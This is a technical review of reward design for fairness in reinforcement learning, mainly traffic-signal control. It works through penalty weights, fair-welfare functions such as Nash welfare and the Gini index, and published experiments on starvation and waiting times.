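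In *Fair and Efficient Traffic Light Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) use a deep Q-network to directly minimise differences in drivers' waiting times while optimising throughput. They report more equal and more efficient control in simulation. The throughput term is needed to keep waits short, since equal waits can all be long.

### A queue-variance penalty at 18 junctions

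The largest of these traffic experiments is the Colorado Springs simulation by Islam and Li. Within 30 metres of a junction, each self-driving car chooses whether to stop or go, and receives

r = r_ego − 0.2 × (variance of the eight queue lengths) − 0.5 × (threat score)

The first term, r_ego, is positive for going and negative for stopping, and its size depends on the waiting time in the car's own queue. The threat score applies when the car chooses to go and rises with the number of vehicles about to enter the junction on crossing paths. The reward drops by another 1 if a built-in safety rule overrides an unsafe decision to go.

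Islam and Li ran each setting ten times for 1,000 seconds and measured the last 500 seconds of each run. The table gives the maximum starvation in seconds, again counting spells with an average wait above 60 seconds. With conventional signals, the maximum was 500 seconds, the entire measured period.

| Self-driving cars | Earlier learned controller | With queue penalty and threat score | The same, with routing |
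|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 437.1 | 242.5 | 281.0 |
| 50% | 344.2 | 254.9 | 210.6 |
| 60% | 269.9 | 228.7 | 177.3 |
| 70% | 272.1 | 196.2 | 108.6 |
| 80% | 330.1 | 191.8 | 151.9 |
| 90% | 374.8 | 139.5 | 69.7 |

At 90% self-driving cars, the new reward cut the longest starvation by 63% compared with the earlier learned controller, and the 99th-percentile wait fell from 128.2 to 60.6 seconds. At 60% self-driving cars, starvation fell by only 15%.

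In the last column, a routing system also steers self-driving cars towards roads where they are scarce, on routes up to 20% longer than their shortest ones. Routing therefore accounts for the further fall from 139.5 to 69.7 seconds, and for part of the 86% reduction that Islam and Li give as their headline figure. When only 40% of cars were self-driving, routing made starvation worse. Islam and Li explain that sending the few controllable cars to one junction leaves too few at others.

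The queue penalty's own contribution is harder to establish because the earlier controller also lacked the threat score. At 90%, the safety rule overrode 20.6% of the earlier controller's decisions to go and only 2.9% of the new one's, and smoother crossing could shorten waits by itself. At 40%, the override rates were almost equal, at 16.5% and 15.7%, yet starvation still fell by 45%, which suggests that the queue penalty helped. But the penalty was a small part of the reward. If the normalised queue lengths run from 0 to 1, their variance cannot exceed 0.25 and the penalty cannot exceed 0.05, a tenth of the largest threat penalty. A run with the threat score and no queue penalty would have isolated the queue penalty's effect.

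Fairness did not increase average waiting here. At 90%, the average wait was 3.71 seconds, a third lower than under the earlier controller. According to Islam and Li, starving an approach causes local gridlock, which then spreads. At the two-road junction, by contrast, every extra service to the side road reduces throughput. A fairness penalty can improve the average only if the policy it replaces was not already the most efficient.

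No rule forces the system to serve a waiting approach, so starvation becomes shorter but still has no upper limit. Even in the best setting, the average wait on some approach stayed above 60 seconds for more than a minute continuously. A single car can also wait far longer than a minute in a queue whose average wait stays low.

### Jobs, patients and language-model requests

Penalties in job scheduling mostly penalize total waiting. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) describes a scheduler for heart scans at a children's hospital. At each step, it receives a penalty of 4 for every waiting patient who came on time and 2 for every one who came more than ten minutes late. The designers count patients instead of minutes because individual waits depend on arrivals, staff breaks and absences that are hard to model. If the steps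 are equally long, however, the sum of these penalties is proportional to total waiting time, with late patients given half weight. These penalties don't prevent the scheduler from repeatedly putting punctual patients ahead of a late one, though a penalty of 10 applies if anyone is still waiting after 5 p.m.

The same scheduler needed another penalty of 10 for leaving a room and a sonographer idle while a suitable patient waited. Early in training, the agent had left them idle even though the reward already penalized it for keeping patients waiting.

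The way a designer scales the penalty can also weaken it. *Improving the Efficiency of a Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Power Management System* (2025) trades wasted energy against waiting in a computing cluster. It divides the total wait in each interval by the maximum total wait possible for the jobs in the queue. If the only job in the queue waits for the whole interval, the result is 1. If nine other jobs each wait for a tenth of the interval, the result drops to 0.19, although the first job waits just as long.

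When jobs have deadlines, the penalty can instead depend on unfinished work. One model in *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* subtracts F times the work still unfinished in a job's last slot before its deadline. The penalty for each job therefore has a fixed maximum, however little service the job receives. The reward also includes a penalty for service given to jobs that later miss their deadlines. Together, the two penalties can make it best to give a large, urgent job no service, since partial service may be wasted.

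*End-to-End Latency-Minimizing and Load-Balanced Request Scheduling for Edge LLM Inference* (2026) assigns language-model requests to servers near the users. Its reward combines the total latency of requests, a penalty for uneven load across the servers and another for exceeding their memory. The latency term covers requests that finish in the current time slot, so a bad assignment affects it only later. The system therefore spreads the eventual reward back over the decisions that led to it. Balancing load between servers is different from fairness between users, because two servers can carry equal loads while a long request on one of them waits behind many short ones.

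### Good scores that hide a stranded user

Queue length, server load and average delay are proxies. Designers use them because the individual waits they care about are harder to measure or learn from. An agent can do very well on a proxy while one user goes without service.

A penalty on queue variance can discourage the service that fairness requires. Suppose that main-road cars now queue at a red light instead of taking another route, and that each road has one car in its queue. On the main road it is a different car in every slot, but on the side road it has been the same car for an hour. The variance is zero, the best possible score. Serving the side car stops the main road for three slots, in which six more cars arrive there. A new side car takes the old one's place, so the queues are then 7 and 1 cars long, and the variance is 9.

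The same can happen when the agent counts cars per road, because the total does not show whether a driver is stuck in a turning lane while cars in the next lane come and go.

Penalties that start at a threshold queue length can miss lone users. *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles* (2024) subtracts a large number whenever the queue in any side-street lane passes a set length, so a single car can't trigger the penalty unless the threshold is below one. The agent learned much faster with this penalty and a second one for switching away from a road that still had a long queue, but the final model was nearly the same as without them.

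Wu, Ghosal and colleagues (2018), in *Delay-Based Traffic Signal Control for Throughput Optimality and Fairness*, found that the last packet problem also occurs at road junctions. They adopt the remedy from wireless networks, ranking movements by how long the front car has waited, and prove that this keeps queues stable under every load the queue-based rule can handle. Average queues may become longer when traffic is bursty or very uneven, so they also offer a weighted mix of the two rules.

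Network-wide averages may hide long delays in a single flow. *Delay-Based Back-Pressure Scheduling in Multihop Wireless Networks* also simulated a grid of 16 nodes with nine data flows, one of which sent its packets in rare bursts. Average queue lengths across the network were similar whether the scheduler ranked flows by queue length or by delay, but the bursty flow's delays had a much longer tail under the queue-length rule. That flow carried so little of the traffic that its delays barely affected the network average.

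## How the result depends on the penalty weight

With the squared-wait penalty, the side car's best wait W at the two-road junction is √(5/c) slots, so the designer sets it only indirectly, through the penalty weight c. Doubling the wait requires dividing the weight by four, so weights of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.0125 give waits of 5, 10 and 20 slots.

If the main road's traffic doubles to four cars per slot, each service turns away 12 main-road cars and lets one side car through. The net loss is 11 cars instead of 5, so throughput becomes 4 − 11/W and the best wait becomes √(11/c). An agent retrained on the new traffic with the weight still at c = 0.0125 will make each side car wait about 30 slots, which exceeds the 20-slot limit by half. Restoring the limit requires raising the weight to 0.0275.

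The table gives the best wait, in whole slots, for three levels of main-road traffic.

| Weight c | 1 car per slot | 2 cars per slot | 4 cars per slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.0125 | 13 | 20 | 30 |

Light traffic causes the opposite error. At one car per slot, a weight of 0.0125 gives a wait of 13 slots and a throughput of 0.85 cars per slot, although the limit would allow 0.90.

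### Why the right weight moves

The weight c converts squared waiting time into an equivalent number of lost cars. At c = 0.0125, 80 squared slots of waiting count as much as one lost car. If a slot lasts five seconds, recording waits in seconds instead of slots makes every squared wait 25 times as large. With the same weight, the best wait then drops from 20 slots to 4.

Published rewards have the same weakness. *HCRide* (Jiang, Yang and Wang, 2025) assigns ride-hailing orders to drivers using a reward that subtracts (1 − α) times the passenger's wait and α times the average squared gap between waits and a regional benchmark. Measuring waits in seconds instead of minutes multiplies the first term by 60 and the second by 3,600, so the same α puts far more emphasis on fairness. *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (2021) uses weights between 0 and 1 for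 fairness to drivers and between 100 million and 10 billion for fairness to riders. The size of a weight therefore doesn't show how much the designer cares about fairness.

The effect of the weight depends on demand outside the invented junction too. Yan and colleagues trained agents with equity factors of 0, 0.25 and 1, using three random seeds for each. The agent with a factor of 0 learned a better policy than the one with a factor of 1 in light traffic, but a worse policy in dense traffic. They chose 0.25 because it did best across the whole range of traffic levels.

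Discounting also lengthens the wait, because the agent loses main-road traffic as soon as it starts a service, while most of the reduction in penalties comes later. At the two-road junction with c = 0.0125, the best wait is 21 slots with a discount factor of 0.99 and 31 slots with 0.9.

Some training code clips each reward to between −1 and 1 to keep learning stable. A slot of main-road green is worth 2 minus the penalty, which clipping cuts to 1, so the penalty doesn't affect the reward during the green until the side car has waited 41 slots. This raises the best wait without discounting from 20 slots to 45. Multiplying the whole reward by a small constant before clipping would avoid this without changing the balance between the terms.

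### Trade-offs that no weight selects

In the worked example, every wait of 3 slots or more is the best choice for some weight. Each extra slot of waiting adds less throughput than the one before, while the penalty rises steadily, so the throughput gain and the penalty balance at a single point.

That changes if the designer replaces the penalty with a bonus b for each side car that passes. Each service reduces throughput by five cars net and earns b, so the average reward is 2 + (b − 5)/W. The agent never serves the side road if b is below 5 and serves it at every opportunity if b is above 5. At exactly 5, all waits give the same average reward. No bonus makes the agent prefer a wait of 20 slots, because total throughput falls linearly as the rate of side-road service rises.

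The problem is worse where the trade-off curve bends inward. Suppose a different junction has three possible signal plans, each scored as cars per minute minus c times the longest wait in seconds.

| Plan | Cars per minute | Longest wait (seconds) | Score at c = 0.1 | Score at c = 0.25 | Score at c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 58 | 55 | 52 |
| B | 66 | 60 | 60 | 51 | 42 |
| C | 80 | 100 | 70 | 55 | 40 |

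With a limit of 60 seconds, plan B is the right choice, since C breaks the limit and A moves fewer cars. But B scores higher than A only if the weight c is below 0.15, and higher than C only if c is above 0.35. No weight meets both conditions, so as the designer raises c, the highest-scoring plan changes directly from C to A.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same for a smooth problem, which is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. Adding c · sin x to the objective gives x = π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for every c above 1, which makes cos x far larger than necessary. No value of c gives the correct answer, which lies between these two points.

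Whether the set of achievable returns has such dents depends on which policies are allowed. According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the achievable returns of stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Every best trade-off is therefore optimal for some weight. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that this guarantee fails for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

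Randomising between plans fills in the dents only for averages. A junction that chooses between plans A and C by coin toss each hour moves 70 cars per minute on average, and its longest wait averages 60 seconds. Those averages are better than plan B's, but in half the hours someone waits 100 seconds, so the dent remains if the limit applies to every individual wait. Even for averages, all the points on a flat face score the same, as they do with the bonus of 5, so the weight does not determine which one the agent learns.

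Tchebycheff scalarisation, a different way of combining the terms, can reach plan B. It compares each option with an ideal point, here 80 cars per minute and a 20-second wait, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With a weight of 1 per car and 0.3 per second, the largest shortfalls are 20 for A, 14 for B and 24 for C, so B wins. In a three-policy example in *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026), a weighted sum finds only two of the three best trade-offs, while a version of Tchebycheff scalarisation finds all three. In tests on *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation tasks, a smoothed version was the most robust of the methods compared on badly dented trade-off curves. However, the ideal point is usually unknown in advance, so the agent has to estimate it during training.

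### What published sweeps found

The most informative sweep for long waits comes from Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*. They simulated four junctions in Kolkata with a reward that combines waiting, queue length, emergency vehicles and two terms for steady, predictable signal changes. Seven sets of weights produced these results, with throughput scaled so that equal weights score 100:

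| Emphasis | Average maximum wait (seconds) | Average wait (seconds) | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 176 | 72 | 100 |
| Stable signals | 149 | 83 | 84 |
| Queues | 142 | 73 | 104 |
| Emergency vehicles | 135 | 79 | 91 |
| Emergency vehicles and queues | 128 | 74 | 98 |
| Emergency vehicles and fairness | 121 | 76 | 93 |
| Fairness | 117 | 74 | 95 |

Emphasising fairness cut the maximum wait by a third compared with equal weights, but lengthened the average wait by 3% and reduced throughput by 5%. Equal weights gave the longest maximum wait of the seven settings, almost the same as the 177 seconds that Payra and colleagues measured after removing the waiting and emergency terms. When they removed only the emergency term, the maximum was 131 seconds. A waiting term in the reward can therefore have almost no effect on the longest wait.

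A larger weight may also reduce fairness. In the student project *Fair-Aurora*, Mbrice and Liu (2026) studied agents that decide how fast to send data over a shared network link. They penalised an agent for exceeding its fair share, with weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and tested it against an agent with no penalty. Jain's fairness index for the two throughputs rose from 0.81 to 0.85 and 0.88, then fell to 0.64 at the highest weight. They attribute the drop to the agent learning to seize the link during the first 50 steps, when it was alone and incurred no penalty. They trained only one agent per weight, so an unlucky training run could also explain the drop. Two agents with no penalty scored 0.90 when tested together, higher than any pair that included a penalised agent.

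A fairness weight can have less effect when other parts of the system also promote fairness. *RideSkill* (2026) varies the strength of a fairness rule from 0 to 1 in five ride-sharing scenarios. Increasing the strength reduced the differences between vehicles with little loss of performance, but it had less effect when the system also sent idle vehicles, typically those with lower incomes, to busy areas. The fairness measure did not include passengers' waiting times.

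Of nine traffic, ride-sharing and network studies that put a weight on waiting or fairness, at least four tried only one or two values:

- Islam and Li report results for a single queue-variance weight of 0.2, which they chose in preliminary experiments.
- Raeis and Leon-Garcia compared squared-wait weights of 0 and 2, and used one value for their throughput-deviation penalty.
- *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* only switched its waiting penalty on and off. Average delay was 10.3% higher without it.
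- Adam and Schmidtner (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, tried 11 weights for bus delay but kept the weight on extreme waits at 0.25.

Results at only two penalty weights don't show how the maximum wait changes at other weights. If the maximum wait is shorter at a weight of 2 than at 0, a weight of 0.2 might achieve most of that reduction, or a weight of 5 might reverse it.

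### Making the weight easier to set

Normalising the terms removes much of the dependence on units and demand. At the two-road junction, the designer can divide throughput by the main road's current flow, so that the reward measures the fraction of that flow the junction serves. A weight of 0.00625 then gives waits of 18, 20 and 21 slots at flows of 1, 2 and 4 cars per slot, compared with 13, 20 and 30 under the original reward. At the heaviest flow, the wait still exceeds the limit by one slot. A designer could choose a weight that meets the limit at that flow and accept slightly shorter waits than necessary at lower flows.

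In a sweep, the designer trains agents at several weights, with several seeds each, and plots throughput against the longest wait. In the two-road example, raising the longest wait from 10 to 20 slots adds 0.25 cars per slot to throughput, while raising it from 20 to 100 adds only 0.20. The plot shows how much throughput is lost under a stricter limit, a comparison that a single weight can't provide. But five weights, three traffic levels and five seeds already require 75 training runs. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names the computation required as the main drawback of learning a whole set of policies.

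Searching for one acceptable weight takes less computation but is still slow. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network in which half the parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty weight by repeatedly halving the search interval took seven full training runs. They also object that lowering a weight relaxes the requirement, just as raising a limit would, but can be mistaken for routine tuning. Their criticism applies only to non-negotiable requirements, and they accept penalties for softer preferences.

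Another option is to train a single policy that takes the weight as an input, π(a|s, w), so that an operator can change the weight without retraining. Adam and Schmidtner did this for traffic lights that give priority to buses. Their network estimates the future bus delay and all-vehicle delay of each action separately, then selects the action with the best weighted sum. They trained one policy for each of 13 simulated junctions, using many different weights during training, and tested each policy at 11 weights with 10 random seeds per weight.

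The same change in the bus weight had very different effects at different junctions. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the mean delay of the worst-delayed 10% of other vehicles from 165 to 198 seconds at a junction in Chicago, but only from 58 to 62 seconds at one in New York. Over the full range of weights, the average delay of other vehicles ranged from 39 to 49 seconds at a San Francisco junction and from 65 to 284 seconds at a second New York junction. Adam and Schmidtner therefore advise operators to monitor the longest delays and lower the weight if those delays exceed a threshold.

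An adjustable policy may perform somewhat worse than one trained for a single weight. At the Chicago junction, an agent trained only for a bus weight of 0.7 kept the worst-10% delay to 169 seconds, compared with 198 for the adjustable policy. At the Los Angeles and New York junctions, the two performed about the same. The fixed-weight agents used a different learning algorithm, so adjustability may not explain the whole gap.

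A second learning agent can adjust the penalty weight as conditions change. *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) simulates a profit-seeking fleet of self-driving taxis in Manhattan. The operator pays a penalty when the share of requests it serves in a district falls below a target, and it observes the current penalty level. A regulator agent adjusts that level separately for each district.

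These adaptive penalties improved the regulator's score by up to 15.6% over fixed ones of the same average size. The gains were largest when the fleet had spare vehicles. At peak times service stayed below target, and the regulator learned to lower penalties where the operator had too few vehicles to comply. A fixed penalty was enough for excessive prices, which the operator could avoid at any time. It cut the share of travellers who faced them from 22% to 1%. The regulator's score subtracts both the service shortfall and the penalty level, so the designer still has to choose their relative weight.

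## Objectives built from fair-welfare functions

A penalty weight sets a fixed trade-off between throughput and waiting, while a fair-welfare function lets the trade-off depend on how well each user is doing. The designer measures an outcome u for every user, such as the number of cars served on each road, and the agent maximises a single score W(u₁, …, uₙ) that gives more weight to gains for worse-off users.

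### Principles and formulas

Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, argued for training agents on such functions and took three principles for them from economics:

- Efficiency means that the score rises when one user gains and nobody loses.
- Equal treatment means that swapping two users' outcomes leaves the score unchanged.
- The transfer principle, also known as the Pigou–Dalton principle, means that moving part of a better-off user's outcome to a worse-off user raises the score, provided it narrows the gap between them.

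The plain total satisfies efficiency and equal treatment, but it doesn't change when welfare is transferred from one party to another. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that it ranks outcomes of 10 and 0 above outcomes of 4 and 4.

Max-min welfare looks only at the worst-off user:

W = min(u₁, …, uₙ)

Max-min gives outcomes of 1 and 5 the same score as outcomes of 1 and 9, so it violates the efficiency principle. Weng also finds it debatable that max-min ranks giving everybody 1 above giving one user 0 and everybody else 100.

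Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the outcomes:

W = (u₁ · u₂ · … · uₙ)^(1/n)

The policy that maximises the product of the utilities, u₁ × … × uₙ, also maximises the sum of their logarithms, log u₁ + … + log uₙ, which network engineers call proportional fairness.

The alpha-fair family has a parameter α that sets how strongly the score favours the worse off. *FairDICE* (2025), a method for learning fair policies from recorded data, uses it in this form:

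W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1

The α-fair welfare function is the plain total when α = 0, is equivalent to Nash welfare when α = 1, and approaches max-min as α grows.

The generalised Gini index sorts the outcomes from worst to best and gives the worst the largest weight:

W = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, where u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … and w₁ > w₂ > …

With a weight of 2/3 on the worse outcome and 1/3 on the better one, outcomes of 4 and 10 score 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 10 = 6. Nearly equal weights bring the index close to the average, and putting almost all the weight on the worst outcome brings it close to max-min.

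*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2022) checked common fairness objectives against a list of axioms. According to *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026), only Nash welfare satisfied them all, while max-min and the Gini index each failed at least one. Fan and colleagues value Nash welfare because it is scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying one user's outcomes by a constant does not change which policy scores best.

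### Service rates at the two-road junction

Let each road's outcome be the number of its cars that pass per slot. If each side car waits W slots, the side road's rate is 1/W and the main road's is 2 − 6/W. The transfer principle does not determine how often to serve the side road, because it covers one-for-one transfers, and here six fewer main-road cars pass for every side car that does. The welfare functions differ in when this trade increases welfare.

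Nash welfare, the product of the two roads' rates, increases when the side road is served more often, as long as the main road's rate is more than six times the side road's. If the side road's rate is x = 1/W, the product is x(2 − 6x), which peaks at x = 1/6, a wait of 6 slots. Each road then gets half the time, since a side-road service takes 3 of every 6 slots. Doubling main-road traffic doubles the product at every value of x, so the peak stays at the same wait.

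Max-min raises the lower rate until the two rates are equal, however much the higher one falls. They are equal when 1/W = 2 − 6/W, so W is 3.5 slots, which the light can average by alternating waits of 3 and 4. The main road's rate falls from 2 cars per slot to about 0.29.

For the Gini index, as long as the side road is the worse off, the score is

w₁/W + w₂(2 − 6/W) = 2w₂ + (w₁ − 6w₂)/W

More frequent service raises this score only if w₁ is more than six times w₂. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3 the ratio is 2, and the best policy never serves the side road. Once the ratio passes 6, the best wait jumps to the max-min answer of 3.5 slots. Because the index is piecewise linear, it produces corner solutions, as does the fixed bonus for each side car.

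The alpha-fair family covers the range between these extremes, with a best wait of 3 + ½ · 6^(1/α) slots. The table compares the functions before and after main-road traffic doubles.

| Function | Side wait at 2 main cars per slot | Main cars that pass per slot | Side wait at 4 main cars per slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | Never served | 2.00 | Never served |
| Alpha-fair, α = 0.5 | 21 | 1.71 | 39 |
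| Nash welfare (α = 1) | 6 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Alpha-fair, α = 2 | 4.2 | 0.58 | 3.9 |
| Max-min | 3.5 | 0.29 | 3.25 |
| Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | Never served | 2.00 | Never served |
| Gini, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.29 | Never served |

The last row is the most worrying for a designer. A Gini index that treats the two roads equally in ordinary traffic stops serving the side road altogether when the main road gets busier, because each side-road service then displaces 12 main-road cars, which is more than the weight ratio of 9.

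The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of function. Suppose the designer applies the weights to waiting times, with 2/3 on the longest wait and 1/3 on the shortest. Main-road cars never wait in this example, so the index is two thirds of the side car's wait. The best policy under this index serves the side road at every opportunity, so no main-road car ever passes.

### Zero service and waiting limits

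Nash welfare is zero when any user gets nothing, so every policy that gives everyone something beats every policy that starves someone. Max-min has the same property, and so do alpha-fair functions with α of 1 or more. When α is between 0 and 1, an unserved user lowers the score by only a finite amount. The first bit of service still raises the score so steeply that the best policy at the two-road junction always serves both roads, provided the agent can adjust service finely enough. But if its only options are to serve 100 cars from one road and none from the other, or 9 from each, the scores with α = 0.5 are 20 and 12, so the agent starves one road. A Gini index also favors starving a user whenever the others gain enough.

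The logarithm of zero is undefined, and programmers often work around this in ways that weaken the protection Nash welfare offers. Fan and colleagues, for example, add a small constant λ to every outcome before taking logarithms. At the two-road junction, a λ of 0.1 cars per slot lengthens the wait under the best policy from 6 slots to 8, and a λ of 0.2 lengthens it to 12. When λ is 0.4 or more, the best policy never serves the side road.

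*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports a case in which a softened score of this kind allowed starvation. The study used Nash welfare with an offset of 5 to choose between settings of its learning methods in Clean Up, a game in which several agents harvest apples. For one method with five agents, the chosen setting produced 1,710 apples, more than the 1,405 from the setting chosen for total harvest, but left one agent with nothing. When the study used the same score to choose across methods, the selected one harvested 1,353 apples and divided them much more evenly.

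Even an exact Nash score doesn't measure when cars are served. Over 600 slots, the best Nash outcome at the junction is to serve 100 side cars and 600 main-road cars. The light can achieve this by serving one side car every 6 slots, or by serving all 100 in the first 300 slots and keeping the main road green for the other 300. Both schedules have the same service rates and therefore the same score under every function above, but under the second a side car waits about 300 slots.

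Even when service is regular, the formula and the junction's layout determine the wait, because none of the functions takes a waiting limit as an input. Nash welfare gives every road an equal share of the time. With one side road, each side car waits 6 slots even if the designer would accept 20, and throughput is 1.17 cars per slot instead of the 1.75 possible with a 20-slot wait. With nine such side roads, each side car would wait 30 slots. Setting α to about 0.51 produces a 20-slot wait with one side road, but the wait rises to 36 slots if main-road traffic doubles and the agent retrains.

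### Fair on average, or fair in every run

When outcomes depend on chance, the designer can average the outcomes across runs and then apply the welfare function, or apply the function to each run and average the scores. Fan and colleagues use a coin toss to show the difference. In traffic terms, suppose two equally busy roads share a light. One policy tosses a coin each morning and gives the winning road a green light all day, so 1,000 cars pass from that road and none from the other. A second policy alternates the green light between the roads, loses a little time at each change, and lets 490 cars through from each.

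The coin-toss policy serves an average of 500 cars from each road, so the Nash welfare of its expected outcomes is 500, compared with 490 for alternating. But one road gets nothing every day, so the policy's expected Nash welfare is 0, while that of alternating is still 490. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example, an even mix of two lopsided actions. The product of the two users' returns is 25 when computed from their average returns, but 9 in any actual run. A balanced action gives 16 either way.

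When users are alike, applying a fair-welfare function to their expected rewards constrains the policy very little. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies a platform that serves many identical participants, such as taxi drivers. It proves that a policy is optimal for a broad class of fair-welfare functions, including max-min and the Gini index, if it ignores participants' identities and maximises the platform's reward plus the weighted average participant's reward. Each driver has the same expected income because each is equally likely to start in any position. But in a particular run, the driver who happens to start near the busiest streets could keep getting the best fares.

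In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique and colleagues argue against Fan and colleagues that only the welfare of expected returns can ensure fair treatment. However, the theorem behind Siddique and colleagues' method concerns expected welfare, which can be lower than the welfare of expected returns when outcomes vary between runs. For preventing starvation, Fan and colleagues have the better case, because having had an equal chance of a green light doesn't help a driver who is stuck at a red one.

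In *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, Ghosh (2026) makes a similar point about clinical trials, where each patient is treated once and the sequence can't be rerun. The agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs, and welfare is the geometric mean of the chosen options' average payoffs over all rounds. The agent can learn to do well in each run about as fast as it can on average, but only if every option has an average payoff above zero. Choosing an option with an average payoff of zero even once makes welfare zero, and an agent that has to explore may be unable to avoid this.

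The length of a run also matters. If the junction tosses its coin every hour and a run lasts a month, the two roads receive nearly equal totals, so the Nash score is high in almost every run even though some drivers wait for hours.

### Why standard value updates fail

Q-learning relies on additive returns. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation, and that continuation does not depend on earlier rewards. Under expected welfare, the best continuation depends on what each user has already received, as in the earlier example of two users with 10 and 2 units, so the agent needs the users' running totals in its state.

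When the objective is the welfare of expected outcomes, how much an action helps depends on what the policy delivers to each user in all other states, so the agent cannot improve one state at a time. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the best plan from the first state is no longer best once the agent reaches the second. They also note that the best policy may have to choose actions at random.

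One way to adapt Q-learning is to keep a separate estimate for each user. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer's deep Q-network predicts a vector of future returns for every action, and the agent picks the action whose vector has the highest Gini score. Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-Learning also keeps a vector for each action, but when it acts it adds what each user has received so far. After t steps it chooses the action a that maximises

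W(rewards so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a))

Fan and colleagues prove that the estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal. They also prove that finding a policy whose Nash welfare is within a certain constant factor of the best is NP-hard, so a general efficient method is unlikely to exist. This holds even when the environment has no randomness, because dividing indivisible goods between people is a special case. Efficient methods do exist for the Nash welfare of expected rewards when the states are few enough to list. Learning can still be slow, since Mandal and Gan's bounds on the welfare lost during learning grow exponentially with the number of users.

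Another approach converts welfare into an ordinary reward. If R is the vector of totals so far and r the latest rewards, the agent receives the increase in welfare at each step:

W(R + r) − W(R)

Over a run, these increases add up to the final welfare, apart from a constant, so any standard algorithm can maximise expected welfare as long as the state includes R. Kim and colleagues and the inference-time method both use this construction. With logarithmic Nash welfare, raising one user's total from 1 to 2 gives a reward of 0.69, while raising another's from 100 to 101 gives 0.01.

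Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the return, can work on the welfare of expected outcomes directly. If Jᵢ is user i's expected return, the chain rule gives

∇W = (∂W/∂J₁) · ∇J₁ + … + (∂W/∂Jₙ) · ∇Jₙ

Each update is then an ordinary update with a weight for each user. A Gini index gives the largest weight to whoever is currently worst off, while logarithmic Nash welfare gives user i a weight of 1/Jᵢ. At the two-road junction's Nash optimum, the main road's rate is 1 and the side road's is 1/6, so a side-road car counts six times as much as a main-road car. This exactly offsets the six main-road cars it displaces.

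### What the experiments found

Weng's traffic controller is an early test of the Gini index. The controller, a deep Q-network adapted to the index, ran one simulated junction with eight lanes. Over 20 runs, its mean wait was 427.05 simulator steps, 1.5% longer than the 420.72 steps of a standard network trained to minimise the mean, but waits were much more even across lanes. The comparison uses lane averages, which can hide a single driver's long wait.

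Siddique, Weng and Zimmer then did 50 runs at an eight-lane junction, applying the index to the waits on its four roads. Each weight was half the one before, so the worst-off road counted eight times as much as the best-off. They adapted the deep Q-network and two policy-gradient algorithms, A2C and PPO. With all three Gini versions, waits varied less between roads than with the originals but were somewhat longer on average. The Gini version of PPO had the best fairness score.

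Fan and colleagues tested Nash welfare on a simulated taxi with several routes, each with an endless supply of passengers. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash score over 50 runs. A weighted sum of the routes' rewards had the lowest, even with the best weights a search found, because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route. A simple rotation that concentrated on one route for 227 steps before moving to the next had a Nash score close to that of Welfare Q-Learning. A policy can therefore have a high Nash score and still leave each route unserved for hundreds of steps.

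Their second test, in which an agent gathers three kinds of resource, demonstrated scale invariance. When they raised the reward for swords to 50, an agent trained on a weighted sum switched to swords and ignored gems, while the Nash agent kept roughly the same balance.

A higher welfare score does not always mean more equal outcomes. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026), a randomised Gini agent had the highest welfare score of the methods compared on a similar gathering task. However, its outcomes varied more between resources than those of the other Gini agents, because it collected more of its top resource.

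The inference-time study has the clearest example of a fair objective that failed to protect the worst off. An agent harvested four crops, and ordinary PPO earned 700 in total but almost nothing from its worst crop. Training PPO on the Gini index raised the worst crop to 52 and cut the total by 31%, to 483. With the same index, A2C earned 613.5, of which 613.3 came from a single crop, and its worst crop earned 0.00. If the index's weights halved from one rank to the next, as in the 2020 traffic tests, PPO's balanced harvest would score about twice as high as A2C's, which would mean that A2C failed to find the harvest that scored better on its own objective.

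## Limits on average waiting, enforced by Lagrange multipliers

A constraint lets the designer set the limit on average waiting first, and an algorithm then searches for the weight that enforces it. A designer who instead chooses a penalty weight or a fair-welfare function learns only afterwards how long users wait.

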